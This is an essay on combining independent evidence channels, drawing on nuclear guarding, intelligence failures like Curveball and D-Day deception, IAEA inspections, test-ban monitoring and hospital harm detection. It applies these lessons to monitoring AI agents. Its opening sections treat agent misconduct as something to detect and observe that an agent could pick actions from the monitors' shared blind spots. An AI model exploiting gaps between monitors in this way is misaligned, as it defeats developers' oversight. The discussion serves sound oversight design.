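Adding protections can also change how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security, for three reasons. A common fault can affect several guards, or an added guard can cause a failure that defeats the others. Guards may put in less effort because they expect others to do the work. Managers may also take more risks because they feel safer.

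The second and third effects could easily arise in AI oversight. If a reviewer working alone catches 80% of problems, two independent reviewers who are each less careful and catch only 55% will together still catch about 80%. If a second monitor cuts the share of misconduct that goes undetected from 20% to 6%, but the developer then gives its agents so much more freedom that misconduct becomes 3.3 times as common, the developer will miss about as many cases as before. The first effect matters too, since a new monitor may need credentials that an intruder could steal.

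The evidence for Sagan's argument is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of his three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds other ways extra guards can do harm, such as making each feel less valued, and cites interviews suggesting that this had happened at some US plants. But he points out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding guards could still bring a substantial benefit. The same seems true of monitors. A developer can keep most of the benefit by checking whether reviewers become less careful and by not loosening other safeguards when it adds a monitor.

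### Testing for independence

Overseers can test whether findings are independent instead of assuming they are. The easiest test is to write down, for each finding, which record it rests on, who could have altered that record, which software or model interpreted it, and whether the person reporting it had already seen the other findings. Findings may have a shared cause if they have any of the first three in common, or if the person reporting one had already seen another.

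Tracing can miss undocumented dependence, such as when two models learned the same mistake from similar training data. An engineer can look for hidden dependence by deliberately removing or falsifying one record in a test run. If three supposedly separate channels all change their verdicts, they depend on that record.

To measure how often channels fail together, overseers need cases whose true answer they know. The nuclear industry creates such cases by staging mock attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* describes how, after 2001, US regulators increased the frequency of these attacks at each operating plant from about once every eight years to about once every three years. An AI developer can create test cases much more often by planting runs with simulated misconduct in ordinary traffic, without telling reviewers which ones they are.

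The developer should test every channel on the same planted cases, so that it can count joint misses as well as individual ones. If channel A misses 20 of 100 cases and channel B misses 30, about six cases should escape both channels if their errors are independent. If 12 escape both, chance is an unlikely explanation, because independent channels with these totals would share at least 12 misses less than 1% of the time. But 100 cases give only a rough estimate of the joint miss rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%.

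Measuring joint false alarms takes a larger sample because they are rare. If A and B raised false alarms independently, we would expect two joint false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs. The backups that affect one run in 1,000 would raise this to about 12. Harmless runs are plentiful, but someone has to check that the runs with two alarms are harmless.

Estimating missed cases from real catches, without planted cases, gives too low a number when the channels share a blind spot. A standard estimate assumes that the channels are independent. If A catches 800 cases, B catches 700 and both catch 560, the estimated total is 800 × 700 / 560 = 1,000. The two channels together caught 940, so an estimated 60 were missed. With the machines that neither channel covers, both catch 622 cases, and the estimated total falls to 900. The channels together caught 878, which leaves an estimate of 22 missed cases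 when the true number is 122. The shared blind spot increases the overlap, which lowers the estimate of missed cases even though the channels miss more.

A third channel with its own record can help correct this. If outside reports reveal 50 cases of misconduct and A and B both missed the same ten, their joint miss rate is probably closer to 20% than 6%. Outsiders mostly notice misconduct that harms someone, so this rate might not apply to other kinds, but it would be a good reason to look for what A and B have in common.

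Planted cases are also limited to the kinds of misconduct that testers have thought of. A joint miss rate of 1% in ordinary cases could be almost irrelevant if an agent looks for shared gaps, because it would choose its actions from that 1%. Developers should also ask some testers to search for actions that every channel misses, and give them full details of how each channel works.

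## Combining sources in intelligence work

Intelligence services have long faced opponents who study how they collect evidence and look for actions that no channel will detect. They respond with all-source analysis, in which one group of analysts draws on everything the separate collectors produce. Someone first grades each report, and the analysts then check whether different reports come from the same original source, weigh rival explanations, and state their judgement and how confident they are in it. A mistake at any of these steps can make weak evidence look strong.

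### Collection

Agencies divide collection into disciplines, which are their channels of evidence.

| Discipline | What it provides | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Reports from agents, defectors and other informants | The source lies, or repeats hearsay as knowledge |
| Intercepts | Messages and other signals | The target keeps secrets off the air, or the messages have an innocent reading |
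| Imagery | Photographs from satellites and aircraft | A picture shows an object but not its purpose |
| Open sources | News, publications and public records | A fabricator can read them too |

Genuine satellite pictures can mislead analysts who don't know how much coverage has grown. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the official US inquiry into the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD) before the 2003 invasion, gives an example. In spring 2002, analysts noticed more tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots, of a type Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s, and concluded that Iraq was making such weapons again. But in March 2002, US satellites had begun photographing many more sites, including depots they hadn't regularly covered before, and the analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown. Some or all of the apparent increase in trucks may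 have come from taking more pictures. After the war, imagery experts re-examined one of the most suspicious depots and saw ordinary maintenance and supply work.

A channel also adds little if the analysts don't understand it. Between June 2000 and January 2003, specialists who measure physical traces of weapons activity produced over 1,000 reports on Iraq, none of which contained a definite sign of forbidden weapons. The reports hardly affected the assessments, partly because analysts were unfamiliar with the methods.

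### Grading reports and tracing their origin

British naval intelligence devised the usual grading system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the content. In the US Army version that Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, A means the source has a history of complete reliability, E means it has a history of invalid information, and F means nobody knows enough to judge it. The best content grade, 1, is for a report that is logical, fits other information and has been confirmed by independent sources. An agent with an excellent record who passes on an improbable rumour might get A5, while a new defector with a plausible story might get F3.

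Under NATO's rules, intelligence officers should judge source and content independently. But Icard, who has designed a formal grading procedure, cites experiments in which officers saw the two grades as strongly correlated and gave more weight to content. A plausible story may therefore make its source seem more reliable.

The best content grade also depends on how well the officer has checked whether reports share an origin. An officer who doesn't know that two reports come from one person can grade a single claim as confirmed, and circular reporting then enters the files with a high grade.

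US rules try to keep intelligence analysts from mistaking one source for several. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite the "most original source" in a form they can use. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive also encourages analysts to summarise which sources matter most to the main judgements, and which ones meaningfully corroborate or conflict with each other. But the summary is optional, and a citation can lead back only as far as the earliest report on file. If two defectors heard the same rumour in the same refugee centre, the file will show two original sources. Somebody has to ask each defector how they know in order to discover the rumour.

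### Weighing explanations and stating confidence

The best-known method for comparing explanations is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, set it out in eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a table whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst discards items that fit every explanation, since they don't help distinguish between the explanations. The analyst then provisionally favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, and checks whether that choice depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is and lists future events that would change the assessment.

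The method can go wrong because the table has no place for base rates. Suppose 5% of a country's munitions convoys carry chemical shells (the numbers are invented). Analysts see a tanker truck, which is three times as likely in a chemical convoy as in a conventional one, and extra guards, which are twice as likely. Both items count against the conventional explanation, so ACH favours chemical shells. But Bayes' theorem puts the chance of chemical shells at only 24%, even if the truck and the guards are independent clues. The table also treats each row separately, so ten reports from one informant can fill ten rows.

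Experiments so far give little support to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned ACH with analysts who hadn't. The ACH group's probability estimates were less coherent and slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found that the ACH group was less likely to use the base rates. Both papers analyse the same experiment with fifty analysts, so they count as one source. Other experimenters have found that ACH didn't reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

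These results don't rule out other benefits of ACH. The experiment gave participants the hypotheses, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. Heuer also recommends ACH because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered, which helps a later reader find the mistake. Still, ACH features in official handbooks in both the United States and Britain, and Dhami and colleagues are right to find its popularity surprising, given how few people have tested it.

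Analysts have to say how sure they are of their judgements. ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. It fixes a scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence depends on the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids stating both in one sentence. An analyst whose only source is an untested defector might therefore write that a weapons programme is likely, and then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgement is low.

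Congress demanded standards of this kind in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence errors on Iraq. The National Intelligence University reports that agencies struggled to apply them because ICD 203 did not define confidence levels. One agency's "high confidence" may therefore rest on less evidence than another's "moderate confidence".

### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons. That judgment rested mostly on one man, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was producing them in mobile laboratories. He had turned up at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to a CBS report relayed by the National Security Archive.

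According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, German intelligence controlled access to Curveball and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. That agency sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Its human intelligence service considered itself a conduit and did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth.

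The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Three other people had reported them, but only once each. One had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that this man was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and by July analysts were using it again. The report went into the October estimate and into the speech that Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, gave to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Another of the three took back his story after the war.

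Some CIA officers already doubted Curveball in December 2002. An internal memo answered them with a list of reasons to believe him, most of which were weaker than they looked:

- His account was detailed and technical, but a liar with some training can supply technical detail.
- Other intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. One CIA officer objected that this showed only that he had been there.
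- UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation". These were independent of Curveball, but discussing a capability is not the same as having it.
- US contractors had reproduced the design and found that it worked.
- A second émigré had reported that a mobile facility was filling munitions.

A contractor based its drawings of the laboratories on the processes that Curveball had described, according to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), which summarises research by the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg. Those drawings were therefore not independent of Curveball's account, although the contractors' work sounds like the strongest item. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* adds that nobody outside knew what the "replication" had involved. At best, it showed that such a laboratory could work, but a competent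 liar would also have described a workable one.

Leitenberg also suggests where the idea of mobile laboratories might have come from. In 1998 the UN inspector Scott Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, who led the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq of having them. If the group's source later repeated this as fact, the source's testimony originated in an inspector's guess. This is conjecture, and it doesn't explain Curveball's claims, since CIA investigators found no connection between him and the group.

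The circularity continued after the invasion, when Curveball helped authenticate evidence for his own claim. Troops found two trailers that seemed to match his story, and he identified parts in photographs of them as similar to those he had described. Post-war investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Readers further from the source had even less chance of noticing the problem. The CIA division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator at first thought the warning unimportant, because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence. Chemical weapons analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had only a small chemical programme, if any, but reports of hidden biological laboratories led them to think a larger one more likely. A policymaker who read about both kinds of weapon would have seen two apparently separate judgements,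 although much of the confidence in the chemical judgement came from the biological one.

Before the war, tracing the reports to their origins would have removed the fabricator and the contractors' design, and would have shown that nearly all the detail came from one man. It would have left two other sources with no known link to him. Suppose the agencies had started at even odds and each source had a likelihood ratio of 3. Four independent sources would then raise the probability to 99%, and dropping the fabricator would lower it only to 96%.

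Sources who have never met can also tell the same lie if they share a motive. The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to gain asylum, and the source who later recanted was also an asylum seeker. If asylum seekers often offer stories about weapons, agencies will hear such stories whether or not the weapons exist. If each of the three remaining sources had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the probability that the weapons existed would be only 63%. Analysts tracing sources therefore need to check for shared motives as well as copying.

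### The deception before D-Day

There is no evidence that anybody directed Curveball. Before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, by contrast, the Allies planted one false story in several German channels at once. English Heritage explains that Operation Fortitude South aimed to convince the Germans that the invasion would come through the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England. It was part of a larger plan, Bodyguard, to mislead them about the time and place.

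To support the story, the planners invented an army in south-east England and put General George Patton in nominal command. Dyck counts 11 imaginary divisions with 150,000 men, and 255 dummy landing craft in Folkestone harbour for German aircraft to photograph. There was also false radio traffic for German listeners to intercept. A second imaginary army, in Scotland, had its own radio traffic and agents' reports. Its purpose, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Operation Bodyguard*, was to keep nine German divisions in Norway.

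Double agents supplied the human reports. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare names the three most important, who all worked for the British security service, MI5. Brutus reported to German intelligence in Paris, Tate to Hamburg and Garbo to Madrid. Anyone in Berlin who compared the three offices' files would have seen separate agents agreeing, although MI5 controlled them all. Garbo also passed on reports from sub-agents he had made up. A German intelligence map of 15 May 1944, which the Allies later captured, shows many of the imaginary units in the east of Britain.

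Suppose each of three channels had a 90% chance of reporting a real army and a 9% chance of reporting one that didn't exist. If the channels were independent, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. But if there was a 5% chance that the British would control all three when there was no army, the ratio would fall to about 14, hardly more than the 10 for a single channel. A fourth channel under the same control would not raise it.

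Grading the agents by their record wouldn't have helped the Germans much either, because MI5 could improve that record with true reports. In the early hours of D-Day, Garbo radioed a warning that the invasion had begun. His German handlers weren't listening, according to County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024), and a warning that late would have done the Allies little harm. But the warning made him look loyal and well informed. A few days later he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come.

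German analysts needed evidence that the British could not shape, such as reports from an agent MI5 didn't know about or photographs sharp enough to expose a dummy boat. The Allies had such a channel in Ultra, the intelligence they obtained by breaking German ciphers. The Germans believed their ciphers were secure, so they had no reason to send false messages in them, and the Allies could use the decrypted messages to check whether the deception was working. Such a channel is valuable only while the opponent doesn't know about it, because an opponent who finds out can plant evidence there too.

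The deception's effect is harder to judge. Maxmin (2016), in *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude*, credits it with keeping Allied casualties lower than expected. That seems too strong. The planners had chosen a story the Germans were already inclined to believe, since the Pas-de-Calais was the obvious place to cross, and the Germans might have kept troops there anyway.

### Israel's surprise in 1973

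On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had received several warnings but had not acted on them in time. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. The official inquiry, led by Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, mainly blamed Aman, the military intelligence service. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), the inquiry found that Aman clung to one assumption, which Israelis call the *konzepzia*. Aman assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had both aircraft able to destroy Israel's air force and Scud missiles to deter Israeli strikes deep inside Egypt.

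Before the Yom Kippur War, Israel received warnings through different channels. Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian source for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned of war on 1 October and again just before it began. But someone who is sure that Egypt won't attack will look for another reason for the families' departure and will suspect the source who predicts an attack.

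An analyst who starts with a strong assumption can see a lot of good evidence and still barely change their estimate. Three independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would raise a 1% chance of war to 56%. If the analyst had started at one in 10,000, the same warnings would raise it only to about 1.2%. If the analyst explained away each warning as it arrived, and so gave it a ratio of 1, even warnings from a hundred channels would leave the estimate unchanged.

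US analysts made the same mistake with Curveball. By 2001, satellite pictures showed a wall across the path he said the mobile laboratories used. The pictures were independent of his account, and they were right. But the analysts dismissed the contradiction, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. When pictures failed to show a mobile facility that another source had reported, the analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it. Unless the pictures had no chance of showing the facility, its absence should have counted at least slightly against the report. The WMD Commission found that in 12 years the agencies hadn't produced a single analysis of whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons.

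Some people dispute that one assumption explains Israel's surprise. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022) describes a continuing argument over whether to blame intelligence officers or politicians, and notes that Prime Minister Golda Meir's government set up the Agranat Commission. The government's own decisions were in question, so it had an interest in an explanation that centred on intelligence, though this doesn't make the explanation false.

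Gaps in coverage may have contributed to the failure. Israel had a secret collection system known as the "special means", and its leaders expected it to warn them of war. Raz's *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* examines whether anyone switched the system on in time, and whether Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, misled the defence minister and the chief of staff into thinking it was working. If they believed it was on when it was off, they would have been reassured when it gave no warning. The Agranat Commission also faulted Zeira for not fully disclosing the intelligence on the Soviet families. His superiors may therefore have had fewer working channels than they thought, regardless of their assumptions about Egypt.

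Zeira came to believe that Marwan was a double agent, which Ynet says intelligence officers have disputed for decades. The suspicion isn't absurd, since the double agent Garbo had also sent a true warning too late to be of much use. But Marwan's warning was correct whoever he worked for, and the departure of the Soviet families was evidence that didn't depend on his honesty.

Collecting more intelligence would probably not have changed the assessment as long as Aman interpreted it. At the time, Aman was Israel's only source of intelligence analysis. Mossad's head, Zvi Zamir, told the commission that his service "was not a forum for assessments", so Mossad ran Marwan but had no formal role in interpreting his warnings. Israel needed a second group of analysts with access to the same raw reports and no commitment to Aman's assumption.

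The Iraq case offers some evidence that dissent helps. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force each dissented from parts of the 2002 estimate, and the WMD Commission judged their views at least somewhat closer to the truth. It recommended formal groups that argue against the prevailing view and are "licensed to be troublesome". Such groups will often be wrong, because the prevailing view is often right, and a country that mobilises its army at every dissent will spend heavily on false alarms. Dissenters are more useful if they name an observation that would settle the disagreement. In Israel's case, they could have asked for confirmation that the special means were switched on.

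## Combining methods in nuclear inspection and patient safety

Intelligence services often learn what a channel missed only after an opponent has succeeded. Nuclear inspectors and hospital researchers have sometimes been able to apply a second method to the same country, explosion or group of patients. Both fields have therefore documented what single methods miss, and hospital researchers have also counted the misses.

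### Why Iraq's accounts balanced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, to check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Before 1991, these inspections, which diplomats call safeguards, consisted mostly of accounting. A country declared its material, and inspectors compared its books with their own measurements:

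material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 150 kg, so it should have 450 kg left. If inspectors measure 449.6 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing 0.4 kg. This check works well for detecting uranium taken from a declared store. But if the country also mines uranium in secret and enriches it at a hidden plant, that uranium appears in none of these amounts. The accounts are equally likely to balance whether or not the hidden plant exists, so balanced accounts have a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about it, however carefully the inspectors measure.

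Iraq had agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been pursuing several routes to a nuclear weapon at both declared and undeclared sites. The Acronym Institute reports that Iraq might have produced one in late 1993. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) says that part of the secret programme was close to research already under safeguards. Inspectors still missed it because their job was to check declared material, and they had no routine reason to enter nearby buildings.

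In an account of the 1991 inspections, the IAEA describes years of press speculation without hard information. National governments held what little other information there was, and the inspectors now received edited versions of it. These can help inspectors decide where to look, but an inspector who can't see the original source can't tell whether two governments are relying on the same defector.

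Accounting also depends on a country declaring all its material at the start. According to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, South Africa's weapons programme produced seven nuclear devices, which it had secretly dismantled by 1991 and disclosed in 1993. If a country in that position leaves some material out of its first declaration, its accounts can still balance every year afterwards. IAEA investigations revealed in 1992 that North Korea had concealed part of its past plutonium production. The country claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but inspectors' samples contained plutonium of more than one age.

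### What wider evidence added

The Agency already had a duty to look for undeclared material, which its governing bodies reaffirmed between 1991 and 1993, but it lacked the evidence to do so. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a country can add to its existing agreement, requires the country to disclose more and lets inspectors visit and sample more places. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes it as the centrepiece of a shift away from routine accounting. The Agency now also makes state-level assessments, which judge a country's nuclear activities as a whole using satellite images and open sources as well as inspections.

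| Method | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | Traces of uranium or plutonium that the country hasn't declared | Inspectors sample the wrong building, or imported equipment was already contaminated |
| Satellite images | New buildings, power lines and traffic | The building has an innocent use, or the work is underground |
| Open sources | Purchases, research papers and company records | Several reports copy one mistaken source |
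| Wider access | Activity at sites that hold no declared material | Nobody suspects the site |

These methods are most useful in sequence. Suppose satellite images show a new building with an unusually large power supply, and trade records show that the country has bought parts suitable for enriching uranium. An ordinary factory could explain either. Inspectors ask to visit, wipe a cloth over the surfaces and send it to a laboratory, which finds particles of highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't have shown what was inside the building, but the inspectors needed them to know where to take the sample.

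If a country applies the Protocol and the Agency finds no sign of diversion, misuse of facilities or undeclared material, the Agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It did so for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. As with any source of evidence that finds no problem, the strength of this conclusion depends on how often inspections detect secret programmes that do exist. Nobody has a good figure for that rate, because too few secret programmes are known. The conclusion also depends on continued access. Iran began applying the Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, after which a lack of new findings there was weaker evidence that nothing was hidden.

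Some governments, including Russia's, have objected that state-level assessments are less uniform than accounting and harder to contest. Accounting uses the same calculation for every country, and a government that disputes the result can ask inspectors to measure again. But two analysts may read the same satellite image differently, and a government can't easily rebut another country's intelligence if it isn't allowed to see it. The objection is supported by a case from 2002, when US analysts misread genuine pictures of tanker trucks in Iraq.

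The Agency can meet part of the objection by using the broader evidence only to decide where to inspect, and basing any accusation on samples that the accused country can test for itself. It would still inspect some countries more often than others, giving those countries more chances of a false alarm. If each visit had a 1% chance of producing one, a country with 20 visits would have an 18% chance of at least one, compared with 5% for a country with five visits. Returning to accounting alone would treat all countries equally, but it would miss every hidden plant.

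### Detecting nuclear tests

The CTBTO, which monitors the world for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, uses four kinds of station:

- Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, which show when and where an underground explosion happened and roughly how large it was.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound travelling through the oceans.
- Infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air.
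- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases.

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations all measure waves, which can help analysts tell an explosion from an earthquake, and an underground explosion from one in the sea or the air. But a large enough conventional explosion produces much the same waves as a small nuclear one, so only the radionuclide stations can confirm directly that an explosion was nuclear.

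The CTBTO's network detected North Korea's underground nuclear test in 2006 at 22 stations and its 2009 test at 61, as more stations had come into operation. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in Yellowknife, Canada, picked up xenon-133, a radioactive gas, but no station found any radionuclides after the 2009 test. The additional detections helped to locate the second explosion, but without radionuclides, the evidence that it was nuclear was weaker in one respect.

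The missing radioactive gas was only weak evidence against a nuclear test, because the rock around an underground explosion can trap it. Suppose analysts were 95% sure that the explosion was nuclear, given its size, its location and North Korea's announcement, and that half of such tests release no detectable radioactive gas (both figures are invented). An ordinary explosion never releases any, so finding none is half as likely if the explosion was nuclear as if it was ordinary, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. This lowers the probability of a nuclear test only to about 90%.

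Japanese scientists found nothing significant in the three weeks after North Korea's nuclear test of 12 February 2013, according to JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. On 8 and 9 April, about eight weeks after the test, the station at Takasaki in Japan detected unusual amounts of two forms of xenon. The CTBTO (2013) also reported lower levels at Ussuriysk in Russia. If analysts had stopped looking after three weeks, they would have recorded a second test with no radionuclides detected.

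The xenon also allowed the scientists to estimate when the fission had happened. Xenon-133 loses half its atoms about every 5.2 days and xenon-131m about every 11.9 days, so the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 doubles roughly every nine days. Fifty-five days after a test, about 4% of the original xenon-131m remains but only 0.07% of the xenon-133, and the ratio has risen almost 60-fold. Seismic stations had already dated the explosion by a different method. Agreement between the two dates is much stronger evidence than the presence of xenon alone, because reactors also release xenon.

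*Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2014) compares the measurements with calculated ratios and wind models. It concludes that the xenon probably came from the February test and escaped seven weeks later, though a single release can't explain all the observations. The ratios gave no information about the material in the bomb, so although the second channel succeeded, identifying that material would have needed another kind of evidence.

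The reverse disagreement arose in 2010. That May, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected xenon and its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, De Geer (2012) argues that the measurements fit a very small nuclear test on 11 May, although he had no seismic signal to support this. The lack of a signal is much stronger evidence against a large explosion than against a tiny one. If the seismic network misses 1% of large tests and 90% of tiny ones, detecting nothing reduces the odds of a large test about 100-fold but hardly changes the odds of a tiny one. De Geer's case therefore depends on ruling out other sources of the xenon, and it remains contested.

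### Several methods on the same patients

Hospitals face a simpler version of the same problem when they try to detect adverse events, which are harms caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Staff can report the events they notice, and reviewers can search the patient's records for others. Researchers have used these methods on the same patients and matched the results event by event.

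Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared case notes with staff incident reports for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. Nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors assessed the cases they flagged. The notes revealed 303 incidents that had caused or could have caused harm, while staff had reported 54, and 33 incidents appeared in both sources. Staff had reported a smaller share of the incidents that caused harm, six of 136, all of which were in the notes.

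At another English hospital, three methods covered the same 288 patients. Record review found 26 adverse events and 40 potential ones. Staff had reported none of the 26, and only one of their 11 reports partly matched anything the record review found. Pharmacists checking prescriptions found 30 drug errors, only three of which the record review also found. The pharmacists corrected errors before they did harm, whereas the reviewers mostly found problems that had continued.

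Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, reviewed 795 records from three US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool look for triggers, such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigate whether harm occurred. They found 354 adverse events this way. The Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searches discharge codes, detected 35, and voluntary reporting detected four.

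These add up to the study's total of 393, which would mean that no two methods ever found the same event. That is hard to believe, because Classen and colleagues put the tool's hit rate at one hospital at 94.9% for patients with at least one adverse event, and a tool that good would hardly miss every event the indicators found. They may have credited each event to only one method. If so, the table understates how many events the indicators and the voluntary reports found, and readers can't work out the real overlap from it.

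The 94.9% also needs some caution because Classen and colleagues measured it against a fuller review of the same patients' records, which would also miss any event that nobody wrote down. They acknowledge that the true number of events is probably higher. They also all had ties to the institute that developed the tool and partly funded the study. These caveats do not improve the result for voluntary reporting, which had a hit rate of 0% at that hospital.

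Adding more reporting systems doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, reviewed 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 adverse events. They then searched four systems holding staff reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims, and found only 18 of the 498 events in any of them. The reported events were not significantly more severe than the others, though with only 18 of them the study could easily have missed a difference.

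More recent work shows the same pattern with less extreme numbers. *Monitoring Preventable Adverse Events and Near Misses* (2021) used a year of data from a 422-bed hospital. Per 1,000 patient-days, record review found 19.9 preventable adverse events, daily safety briefings found 5.4, and incident reports found 3.4. But the briefings also found 31.9 near misses, compared with 7.8 from incident reports. Record review is good at finding infections and drug-related harm, while conversations between colleagues can reveal mistakes that somebody caught in time.

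*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), followed up on an earlier review that had found 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) gives the hospitals' answers about 266 of these events. Their reporting and surveillance systems had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, so the share missed lies between 49% and 65%. Staff had often noticed what happened but didn't count it as harm because their hospital used a narrow definition, and a more sensitive detector wouldn't have changed that. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture.

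### Estimating what every method missed

The overlap between two methods can give an estimate of how many events neither found. Biologists who count animals by catching, marking and releasing them call this capture-recapture. Let N be the true number of events, n₁ and n₂ the numbers each method finds, and m the number they have in common. If the methods are independent, the first should find the same share of the second's events as of all events:

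m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one method finds 40 events, another finds 30, and 12 events appear in both sets. The first method found 12 of the second's 30 events, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all events, the total is 100. Together they found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so both missed the other 42.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* estimates the missed cases with an equivalent formula, bc/a, where a is the number of cases both sources found, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them found. In the example this is 28 × 18 / 12, which again gives 42. Because the sources have only 12 events in common, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a 95% interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

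Positive dependence makes the estimate too low, as it did when neither channel A nor channel B covered certain machines. Suppose the true total is 150, but neither method can detect 50 of the events. The two methods search the other 100 independently and find 40 and 30, with 12 in common, as before. The formula still gives 100, which implies that 42 events were missed, when the true number is 92. If the methods had been independent across all 150 events, they would have had only eight in common.

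The same thing happens when one source alerts another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the people who notify the disease registers, so a case in one source is likely to be in the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* suggests that a doctor in Norway who certifies a death at work may know about it because the police and the labour inspectorate do. The researchers in Bohol found that two official sources were highly interdependent, so they merged them before comparing them with church records.

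Applying the formula to the hospital data shows how much the result depends on which two methods are combined. In *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology* (2013), Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues had two teams review the same 350 records from a Swedish orthopaedic department, each with a different method. Before the teams compared results, one had found 151 of the 160 known events and the other had found 99, which implies that they had 90 in common.

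| Pair of methods | First found | Second found | Both found | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case notes and staff reports (Sari and colleagues) | 303 | 54 | 33 | 496 | 172 |
| Two reviews of the same records (Unbeck and colleagues) | 151 | 99 | 90 | 166 | 6 |
| Staff reports and patients' complaints or claims (Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 72 |
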